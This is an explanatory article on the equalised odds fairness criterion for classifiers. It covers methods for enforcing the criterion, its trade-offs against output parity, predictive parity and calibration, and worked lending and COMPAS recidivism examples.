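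Groups selected at equal rates can have different error rates even when no one has bad intentions. A company that has mostly hired from one group knows more about that group and has more data on it, so a classifier trained on its records may select almost at random from the other. An ordinary credit score can also produce large differences. *Classification* analyses US data in which equal acceptance rates produce a false positive rate for Black borrowers more than three times that for Asian borrowers.

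### Choosing between them

The main argument for equal error rates is that they permit a perfect predictor. Hardt and colleagues object that output parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, although a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly can hardly count as discriminatory. Suppose the lender knew who would repay. To lend to 60% of each group, it would have to make 300 loans in Group 2 to people it knew would default, and to lend to 30% of each, it would have to refuse 300 people in Group 1 who it knew would repay.

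Yeom and Tschantz calculate that under output parity, the average of the two groups' accuracies can be at most one minus half the gap in base rates, or 85% in the lending example. The lender's original classifier is only 80% accurate in each group, so this limit would not be its main problem. The limit matters more when predictions are good or the groups' base rates are far apart. For example, Yeom and Tschantz say that requiring equal selection rates for men and women could make a model of physical strength useless.

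Requiring equal error rates also avoids turning qualified people away to meet a quota. Zafar and colleagues warn that requiring equal selection rates risks reverse discrimination when reliable labels are available, and they cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores. Equal error rates would not require such a step if the label recorded who was qualified, since a group with a larger share of qualified members could have a higher selection rate.

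This case for equal error rates depends on correct labels, whereas an auditor can check output parity without labels, even where past decisions are suspect. Bargh and colleagues describe several uses of output parity in the Netherlands, including an investigation of whether students who received a government grant were eligible for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also requires such a check when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. The check compares a group's share of the people chosen with its share of the population, and the two shares match if and only if selection rates are equal.

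A check without labels can still mislead in both directions. An auditor who sees only selection rates of 56% and 38% cannot tell whether the groups have equal error rates but different base rates, as in the lending example, or equal base rates and a classifier that treats one group worse. Equal selection rates can also hide unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues therefore suggest at least estimating whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions, and they criticise the institute's framework for not mentioning false positive or false negative rates.

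Yeom and Tschantz argue that people who disagree about whether to require equalised odds or output parity may share a goal but disagree about the data. They propose avoiding "disparity amplification", where the gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in true outcomes. If the labels are accurate, equalised odds prevents amplification and still permits a perfect predictor. If the groups do not differ in their true outcomes, output parity does the same, and any gap in selection rates is amplification. Under that second assumption, the whole 18-point gap in the lending example would be unjustified, even though the lender passed the error test.

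Often only part of the gap in the labels is real, so Yeom and Tschantz propose that the gap in selection rates should be no larger than that part. If half of the 30-point gap in repayment were real, for example, the lender could have a selection gap of up to 15 points, so its 18-point gap would be slightly too large. This compromise seems more sensible than assuming that all or none of the gap is real, but somebody has to choose what share to treat as real, and the true outcome is usually impossible to measure.

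Accurate labels may not settle whether selection rates should be equal, because a real difference between groups can result from injustice. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed by the time they apply for a job. Two groups with the same potential can end up with different abilities because one went to worse schools or had fewer connections. An employer who measures those abilities correctly makes no error, yet one could argue that selection rates should still be equal because the difference should never have arisen.

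Hertweck and colleagues argue that knowing whether the differences between groups are just is not enough to decide whether selection rates should be equal. They offer two counterexamples to the universal rule that selection rates should be equal if and only if the differences come from faulty measurement or unjust social conditions. The consequences of the decision also seem relevant. If a hospital hires surgeons who were poorly trained through no fault of their own, its patients bear the risk.

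## How a classifier is made to satisfy the criterion

An ordinary learning algorithm minimises mistakes overall and does nothing to keep error rates equal across groups. A designer who wants equal rates can change the training data, the training procedure, or the decisions the trained classifier makes. Hardt and colleagues and Zafar and colleagues each proposed a method in the papers that introduced the criterion. The former adjust decisions after training, called post-processing, while the latter add a constraint to the training. Researchers still use both methods as baselines for newer ones.

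### Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing builds a new rule on top of a finished classifier or score. The new rule may use only the original output, the person's group and a random number. To build it, the designer needs a sample of people with known groups and labels, but not their features or the training code.

The simplest case is a classifier that only answers yes or no. Suppose a bank's classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in Group 1, but 60% and 20% in Group 2, and that half of each group would repay. For each group, the bank chooses a probability p of lending to someone the classifier approved and a probability q of lending to someone it rejected. The group's new rates are

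new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR).

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 leaves the decisions as they were. Setting both to 0 refuses everyone, setting both to 1 accepts everyone, and setting p = 0 and q = 1 reverses every decision. These four choices are the corners of a parallelogram on ROC axes, and the bank can reach any point inside it by choosing p and q.

Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the bank must choose a point where their two parallelograms overlap. In this example Group 2's parallelogram lies entirely inside Group 1's, and its most accurate point is the one Group 2 already occupies. The bank can move Group 1 there with p = 5/7 and q = 1/7. It then refuses two in seven of the Group 1 applicants whom the classifier approved and lends to one in seven of those whom it rejected, chosen at random in both cases. This makes the error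 rates equal. Accuracy falls from 85% to 70% in Group 1 and stays at 70% in Group 2, where nobody is better off.

With realistic numbers, a computer finds the best probabilities. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the task as a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Theirs has four unknowns, two for each group, and standard software solves a programme this small almost instantly.

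A score gives the bank more options because each threshold is another point on the group's ROC curve. By mixing thresholds at random, the bank can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. The points available to every group are therefore those below all the curves. The best equalised odds classifier lies on the lower edge of the curves taken together, so the group that the score predicts worst sets the limit for everyone.

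If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, one fixed threshold per group is enough. If they do not, the bank needs to randomize some decisions in the groups with the higher curves. Say the target is a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and that Group 2 reaches it with a threshold of 580. In Group 1, a threshold of 600 gives rates of 90% and 30%, and a threshold of 650 gives 70% and 10%. The bank can lend to everyone in Group 1 who scores above 650, refuse everyone below 600, and toss a coin for those in between. Its average rates for the group are then 80% and 20%. But a Group 1 applicant with a score of 610 may get a loan while one with 640 does not, which would be hard to explain to the second applicant.

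Equal opportunity does not require randomized decisions because, if the ROC curves are continuous, each group has a threshold that gives any true positive rate the bank wants.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is the best possible estimate from the features and the group, post-processing it gives the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds. A score close to the best gives a classifier close to that one. Even the best such classifier may be poor, so they advise designers to look for better features and more data first, and to post-process only when that is no longer an option.

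### What a lender would give up

To estimate what satisfying the criterion costs a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. A person counted as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, which corresponds to a common cutoff score of 620. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would not.

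| Policy | What is the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Chance of repayment at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Output parity | Selection rate | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy costs almost no profit, but under it Black applicants who would not default are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removes that difference at a cost of 7.2% of the profit. Equalised odds costs 19.8% because the scores are more accurate for white applicants than for the other three groups. The lender can still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but equalised odds requires it to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify, which makes it slightly harder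 for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group. If poor predictions about that group reduce its profit on everybody, it has a reason to collect better data. They seem right about the lender's incentives, but the reliable borrowers it now refuses also lose. The percentages depend on the assumed 82% and on a broad definition of default. Someone with an 18% chance of defaulting on any account has only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

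### Constraining the training

An organisation cannot use post-processing if it does not know people's groups when it makes decisions, or is not allowed to use them. Zafar and colleagues designed their method partly for this case. It applies to classifiers, such as logistic regression, that draw a boundary through the space of features and classify people by which side they fall on.

Training such a classifier means finding the boundary with the smallest loss. The loss is usually convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The obvious way to add fairness is to allow only boundaries for which the groups' error rates differ by at most ε, but these boundaries do not form a convex set. The constraint also gives the algorithm no slope to follow, because an error rate is a count divided by a total. When the boundary moves slightly, usually nobody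 changes sides and the rate stays the same, but when somebody does, it jumps.

Zafar and colleagues therefore replace the count with a quantity that changes smoothly. Let g be zero for everyone whom the classifier gets right, and minus the distance to the boundary for everyone whom it gets wrong. To equalise false positive rates, g includes only mistakes about people with negative labels, and to equalise false negative rates, only mistakes about people with positive labels. The constraint is that the covariance between g and group membership must lie between −c and c, where c is a small number that the designer chooses. With N₀ and N₁ people in the two groups and N altogether, the covariance works out as

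(N₀ × N₁ / N²) × (average g in group 1 − average g in group 0).

The constraint thus limits the difference between the groups' average g, which measures how far mistakes lie on the wrong side of the boundary. This is only a proxy for the difference in error rates. Ten mistakes at a distance of 0.1 add up to the same g as one mistake at a distance of 1, so two groups of equal size can have a covariance of zero even when one has ten times as many errors.

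Even the proxy is not convex, because the two groups enter the constraint with opposite signs, so one part is convex (curves upwards) and the other is concave (curves downwards). This makes the problem a convex-concave programme. The usual heuristic replaces the concave part with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. It tends to work well in practice but may stop at a boundary that is not the best one.

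### When fixing one error rate worsens the other

An experiment in the same paper shows the risk of constraining only one error rate. Zafar and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial people in two groups, one of which was harder to classify. Without constraints, the false positive rate was 33% in the harder group and 8% in the other, and the false negative rates were 26% and 12%. The table shows the results of training the classifier with each constraint, without using group membership in its decisions. The gaps are the harder group's rate minus the other's, in percentage points.

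| Constraint | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 25 | 14 |
| Equal false positive rates | 77% | 0 | 19 |
| Equal false negative rates | 77% | 55 | 4 |
| Both | 69% | −1 | 6 |

The algorithm moved the boundary to put more of the harder group on the positive side, so that it would miss fewer positives in that group. Many of the people it moved had negative labels, and the false positive gap more than doubled. Constraining both error rates nearly closed both gaps but lowered accuracy by 11 points instead of 3.

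In a second artificial population, one group had the higher false positive rate (30% against 14%) and the other had the higher false negative rate (31% against 12%), so the classifier was in effect too generous to one group and too strict with the other. Constraining either rate reduced both gaps to about one percentage point and lowered accuracy only from 78% to 75%. A designer who wants to equalise only one rate should therefore first check whether the same group has the higher rate of both errors, because if it does, the harm may move to the other rate.

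### Predicting who will reoffend

Zafar and colleagues also compared methods on real data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending that has prompted a public dispute over racial bias. They trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, using age, gender, race, number of prior offences and type of charge to predict whether each person would reoffend within two years. They did not test the tool's own scores.

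Without constraints, the classifier was 66.8% accurate. Its false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. It therefore overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants.

The table shows accuracy on people outside the training data, averaged over five random splits. The numbers in brackets are the remaining gaps in false positive and false negative rates (Black minus white, in percentage points). Reweighting is a simple baseline that repeatedly retrains the classifier, each time raising the penalty for mistakes on the group with the higher error rate.

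| Method | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | – | 66.8% (18, −30) |
| Covariance constraint | 66.0% (6, −14) | 66.2% (3, −10) | 66.1% (3, −11) |
| Reweighting | 64.3% (3, −11) | 66.0% (0, −7) | 66.0% (1, −9) |
| Post-processing | 65.9% (2, −8) | 65.3% (−6, −1) | 64.5% (−1, −1) |

Only post-processing came close to equalised odds, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. A rule that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 53% of the time, and the original classifier was only about 14 points more accurate than that, so post-processing removed a sixth of its advantage. The covariance constraint lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but left a false negative gap of 11 points. Zafar and colleagues suspect that the training set of 2,639 people was too small to estimate the covariance well. Differences of a point or two between methods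 mean little here, since the false positive gap on one test set has a standard error of about two points.

The covariance constraint did no better than simple reweighting on these data, although reweighting's accuracy fell to 38% on the artificial population with a harder group when it had to equalise both rates. The comparison cannot show how well a classifier that ignores race would do, because all the methods used race as a feature when making decisions. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) left COMPAS out of a much larger comparison because other researchers had found serious problems in how the data were collected and measured.

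### Putting a price on unequal errors

The covariance constraint works only for certain kinds of classifier. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, object that such methods usually guarantee fairness only under strong assumptions about the data. Their alternative works with any learning algorithm that can penalize errors on some training examples more than on others.

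One method treats training as a game between a learner that tries to minimize mistakes and an auditor that penalizes unequal error rates. Suppose the learner's first classifier has too high a false positive rate in Group 1. The auditor then raises the penalty for a positive prediction on members of Group 1 with negative labels. The learner retrains with the new penalties, the auditor checks the error rates and adjusts the penalties again, and they repeat this until neither could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its strategy. If the penalty for a correct positive prediction exceeds the penalty for a mistake, the learner trains on that example as if its label were negative.

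The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each decision, the system draws one of them and uses its answer. Agarwal and colleagues show that, on the training data and up to the preset tolerance, the mixture is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraint. The method can handle equalised odds, equal opportunity and output parity. It cannot handle predictive parity or calibration, because these depend on how often people with a given prediction have a positive label, and the set of people with that prediction changes whenever the classifier does.

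They also criticise post-processing because it needs the protected attribute for every decision and may miss the most accurate fair classifier. Results on the artificial population with a harder group give some support to the second criticism. When both error rates had to be equal, post-processing was 67% accurate and the covariance constraint 69%, even though only post-processing used group membership. The comparison is not quite even, because the covariance constraint left a gap of 6 points between the groups' false negative rates.

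### Which method costs the least accuracy

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair to it for two reasons. The competing methods often started from different underlying models, so one could look better just because its model was more accurate. Researchers also usually used post-processing to make the error rates exactly equal, while the other methods left a gap between groups and so lost less accuracy.

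To correct for the first problem, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". To measure how good the scores of a model trained with a fairness constraint are, they choose, without any fairness constraint, the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy. For the second problem, they wrote a version of the linear programme that lets the groups' true and false positive rates differ by up to a chosen amount. Even a small tolerance can make the coin unnecessary. In their illustration, the best solution with a tolerance of five percentage points used one fixed threshold for each group.

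They combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, including the one from Agarwal and colleagues, and trained 1,000 models on each of five tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income. Further tests brought the total to about 11,000 models on six datasets. For each task, they picked the model with the most accurate scores, ignoring fairness, and post-processed it to every level of the gap in error rates between groups. At every level, its accuracy matched or beat that of all the other models, within the margin of error.

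This is strong evidence that better scores matter more than elaborate fairness training, at least for data in tables. Training with fairness constraints can also be slow. The auditor-and-learner method took about ten times as long as the ordinary version of the same algorithm. But on three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, so such methods can still be useful for producing good scores. The study did not cover images or text, and other researchers have constructed theoretical cases in which post-processing does badly. Hardt is a co-inventor of post-processing, but the code and detailed results are public.

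The number of groups also matters. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalised odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but 16 points in a version with just Black and white people. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups, so adding groups adds more pairs that can differ.

The accuracy a designer loses also depends on how much of the gap they remove. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures a prediction's usefulness by how much information it carries about the label, and its unfairness by how much it carries about the group once the label is known. Xu proves that each further reduction in unfairness loses at least as much usefulness as an equal reduction before it. Error rates show why. If one classifier has a gap of 20 points and another has none, a system that picks between them with a coin toss has a gap of at most 10 points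 and an accuracy halfway between the two. The most accurate classifier with a gap of at most 10 points must be at least that accurate, so removing the first half of the gap never causes more than half of the total loss in accuracy.

The COMPAS figures fit this pattern, although they come from different methods. The covariance constraint removed most of both gaps and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while post-processing removed nearly all of the rest and lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Allowing a small gap may therefore preserve a good deal of accuracy, although the people who bear the extra mistakes may not think the tradeoff is justified.

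### Deciding without the protected attribute

Every method so far uses the protected attribute in training, but not all of them need it at the time of the decision. Post-processing does, and two people with the same score may get different answers because they belong to different groups, which is disparate treatment in the narrow sense. The covariance constraint and the auditor-and-learner method can produce a classifier that makes decisions without the attribute.

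Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens when the data used to set the post-processing probabilities contain errors in people's recorded group, but the bank knows their true group when it decides. The adjustment cannot widen the original gaps if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and label, errors in the recorded group must be unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Second, among people with the same label, the shares of wrong records in the two groups must add up to at most 100%. If either condition fails, the adjustment can widen the gaps. The first seems more likely to fail in practice, for example when an organisation guesses race from an address and the classifier also uses the address.

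Ignoring the protected attribute can reduce accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Zafar and colleagues put the loss at about five percentage points in their artificial data. In the population where the two groups suffered opposite kinds of error, the group-blind classifier was 75% accurate and post-processing was 79% accurate when each had to equalise both error rates. In the two other populations, the group-blind classifier was about as accurate as post-processing once each had small gaps in both rates.

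*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) raises a more basic objection to group-blind training. If other features completely reveal a person's group, a flexible classifier can reconstruct it and treat people exactly as if group membership were an input, so the classifier is group-blind only in form. If the features partly reveal the group, the classifier will favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

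Lipton and colleagues' first example is an invented employer who has always hired on work experience alone. Women have 5 years of experience on average and men have 11, so the employer has hired far more men. Women also tend to have longer hair. Lipton and colleagues trained a group-blind classifier on these records with a constraint to equalise hiring rates. The classifier equalised them by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the employer would have hired, and accepted long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected.

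The same thing happened with real applications to a US master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They trained one classifier with the constraint and one without. The constrained classifier rejected 43 people whom the other admitted, including 5 women whose other features, such as country and field of interest, were more typical of men. The constraint raised the women's selection rate from 71% of the men's to 78% at most. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it slightly more at the same accuracy, and nearly equalised the rates when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one further point.

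These experiments are about output parity. Lipton and colleagues also show that separate thresholds are optimal when the requirement is equal false positive rates, but they say their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. Their argument that separate thresholds preserve the ranking within each group does not fully apply to equalised odds either, since that may require choosing at random between two thresholds. But the basic problem is likely to arise under any of these criteria, because a classifier that has to correct a difference between groups without using group membership must rely on features correlated with it.

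The conflict disappears when, among people with the same label, the features carry no information about group membership. A classifier that uses only those features will then have equal error rates. Xu proves that, if every label also occurs in every group, no classifier with perfectly equal rates can be more useful than the best one that ignores the group. He acknowledges that raw data may not meet the first condition. When they don't, the designer must choose between treating groups differently openly and doing so less precisely through proxies. The first option is usually easier to inspect but more likely to look like unlawful discrimination.

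### Models that need no training

Some of the most accurate models for tabular data no longer have a training step in which a user could add a constraint. These models, called tabular foundation models, are neural networks that their developers have pretrained on many tables. A bank, for example, can give such a model labeled records of past applicants along with the records of new applicants, and immediately get predictions for the new applicants without changing the network.

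In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 120 tasks from US census data. TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 were the most accurate of all the models they tested and among the least fair. They train their own model, FairTFM, for fairness during pretraining. For each artificial table, they pick a column at random to serve as the protected attribute. One part of the network learns to predict that column, and the rest learns to hide the information needed to predict it. A bank using FairTFM marks the protected attribute for its past applicants but does not need it for new ones.

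FairTFM's gaps between groups were 32% to 75% smaller than TabPFNv2.5's, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower, depending on how heavily pretraining weighted fairness. FairTFM's much simpler network may explain part of the lost accuracy. On income data from Alabama, FairTFM did about as well as models trained with the method of Agarwal and colleagues when the protected attribute was gender, but worse on error rates when it was age. This may be because pretraining discourages any link between the prediction and the group, including links that the labels would explain. That target is closer to output parity than to equalised odds.

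### Groups too small to measure

All these methods rely on error rates from a sample, and combinations of attributes such as race, sex and age produce very small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives an example in which combinations of protected attributes divided 4,522 training examples from a standard income dataset into 228 subgroups. On average, each subgroup had 20 people, only 5 of whom had a positive label. With 5 people, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Most of the gaps that an algorithm finds in such groups could be due to chance, and if it tries to remove them, it loses accuracy without making the classifier fairer to new people.

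The paper's solution, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The accompanying measure of unfairness works the same way. A 12-point gap counts as 3 points if its confidence interval runs from 3 to 21, and as zero if the interval runs from −6 to 30.

The difference was clearest on a German credit dataset with 500 training examples, where almost all of the gaps were statistically insignificant and may not have existed. The test used log loss, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are (lower is better). With SAFER, the log loss stayed at about 0.53, as good as with no fairness penalty. When the researchers removed the significance threshold and applied a strong penalty to every gap, it rose to 0.69, the same as giving every applicant a 50% chance.

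However, a real gap in a small group can also fail to reach significance, and SAFER will then do little to correct it. As a result, the groups with the least data get the least protection. More data about these groups would show which gaps are real and could also improve the predictions.

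## What the criterion costs and misses even when labels are accurate

Suppose a court uses a risk score to decide which defendants to detain before trial. Group 1 has 500 defendants with a 10% risk of reoffending and 500 with a 60% risk. Group 2 has 800 defendants at 10% and 200 at 60%. The court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. Suppose also that all the labels are accurate, including those of detained people, even though a real court could not observe whether they would have reoffended if released.

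| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Would reoffend, not flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend, not flagged | 450 | 720 |
| Base rate | 35% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 40% |

The court applies the same standard to everyone. Its scores are calibrated, since people with a given score reoffend equally often in both groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. But it fails equalised odds, because a defendant who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be detained in Group 1 as in Group 2. Biased labels cannot explain this difference.

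### Predictive parity against equal error rates

An identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the gap. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its flags that are right. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

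FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For Group 1 this is 0.538 × 0.667 × 0.857, or 31%. For Group 2 it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%.

Under predictive parity and equal false negative rates, the middle and last factors are the same for both groups. The false positive rates must then be proportional to the first factor, the odds of reoffending. In the example, Group 1's rate would have to be 2.15 times Group 2's. The one useful exception is a classifier whose flags are always right. Its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rates can be equal too.

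When base rates differ, the court therefore has to give up one of three things, and Chouldechova considers each option. It could keep 60% of its flags correct and lower Group 1's false positive rate to 10% by detaining only a random third of that group's 60%-risk defendants, but it would then miss 72% of those who would reoffend. It could instead equalise the false negative rates at 40% by detaining 70% of these defendants, but the false positive rates would still differ, at 22% and 10%.

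The remaining option is to satisfy equalised odds and give up predictive parity. Post-processing gives the most accurate rule that does this using the court's scores. Under this rule, the court detains 77% of Group 1 defendants with a 60% risk. In Group 2, it detains all defendants with a 60% risk and 15% of those with a 10% risk.

| | One threshold (Group 1, Group 2) | Equalised odds (Group 1, Group 2) |
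|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 31%, 10% | 24%, 24% |
| False negative rate | 14%, 40% | 34%, 34% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60%, 60% | 60%, 41% |
| Defendants detained | 500, 200 | 386, 322 |
| Mistakes | 250, 160 | 273, 258 |

The court detains about as many people as before, but only 364 of them would have reoffended, down from 420. It releases 114 people from Group 1 with a 60% risk and detains 122 people from Group 2 with a 10% risk. Its mistakes rise from 410 to about 530, only slightly fewer than the 550 it would make by releasing everybody. The increase is unusually large because the example has only two levels of risk. A court with a full range of scores could instead detain people from Group 2 who were just below the threshold.

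### The same conflict for scores

Many courts give the judge a score and no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem for this case. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group with a score of 60%, 60% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score.
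- Balance for the negative class: people with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false positive and false negative rates. The court's scores violate both. Defendants who would not reoffend have an average score of 25% in Group 1 and 15% in Group 2. Those who would reoffend average 53% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2.

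The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. Calibration implies that the average score of the whole group is b, so (1 − b) × x + b × y = b. Rearranging gives

x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then either b is also the same or y is 1. If y is 1, then x is 0, so every positive has a score of 100% and every negative has a score of 0%.

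Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This also holds for scores that people assign by judgement. The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one.

Calibration is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but it applies to each score separately, while predictive parity applies to everyone above the threshold taken together. If 100 of the 500 people flagged in Group 1 had a risk of 90% rather than 60%, the scores would still be calibrated, but 66% of the group's flags would be correct, compared with 60% in Group 2.

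### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County through a public records request. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table shows their results for the Black and white defendants with two years of records.

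| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased against Black defendants because of the unequal error rates. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both races, and other researchers argued that the scores were calibrated. Both sides had their numbers right, and the figures that support Northpointe appear in ProPublica's own results.

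Base rates account for much, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. With equal false negative rates and exact predictive parity, their false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91. The slightly more reliable ratings of Black defendants reduced the ratio, but their lower false negative rate increased it by more.

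Raising the cutoff from 5, which some critics called too low, to 8 did not remove the disparity. At the higher cutoff, ProPublica found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. Among people who were not rearrested, she found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, gender, prior offences and type of charge.

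The fact that predictive parity makes a gap unavoidable does not make the gap harmless. Chouldechova imagines a judge who gives higher-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If defendants whom COMPAS rated higher-risk were sentenced to 12 months and the rest to none, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that the best option may sometimes be to give up predictive parity, which requires higher-risk ratings to be right equally often for both races. If COMPAS had had the white defendants' error rates for both races, 70% of its higher-risk ratings of Black defendants would have been right, compared with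 59% for white defendants. A Black defendant would in effect have needed a worse record than a white defendant to get the same rating.

The figures need some caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Rearrest is also a flawed measure of reoffending, and Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show that the true disparities could be larger than the measured ones even if both races reoffended equally often. A higher-risk rating is advice to a judge, so these are not the error rates of actual detentions. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely related to what happens to people, and that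 we have to study the organisations that use them.

### One standard, unequal rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a difference in error rates is a poor test of discrimination. They start from the costs and benefits of each decision. If preventing a crime has benefit B and detaining someone has cost C, then detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × B > C, that is, when r > C/B. A threshold of 50% means that preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention. If B and C are the same for everyone, the best threshold is also the same for everyone.

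Whether a court applies this standard equally depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, whom economists call marginal. Error rates are averages that also include people far from the threshold. Group 1 has a higher false positive rate because it has more people at 60% and fewer at 10%, even though the court treats people at each level the same way in both groups. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

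A group's false positive rate can also fall when its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce minor drug laws that mostly affect Black people. In the running example, suppose police arrest another 1,000 members of Group 1 for minor offences, each with a 10% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all, and 900 would not reoffend. Group 1's false positive rate falls from 31% (200 of 650) to 13% (200 of 1,550), and its false negative rate rises from 14% to 33%. Both rates are now close to Group 2's, but the court has not treated anyone better, and police have arrested 1,000 more people.

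Worse information can also reduce the false positive rate. Suppose the court could no longer distinguish Group 1's 500 low-risk defendants from 338 of its high-risk ones. It would assign all 838 their average risk of 30% and detain only the other 162. The scores would still be calibrated, the flags would still be right 60% of the time, and the false positive rate would be 10% in both groups. A test of false positives alone would miss the change, but a test of both error rates would detect it, because Group 1's false negative rate would be 72%.

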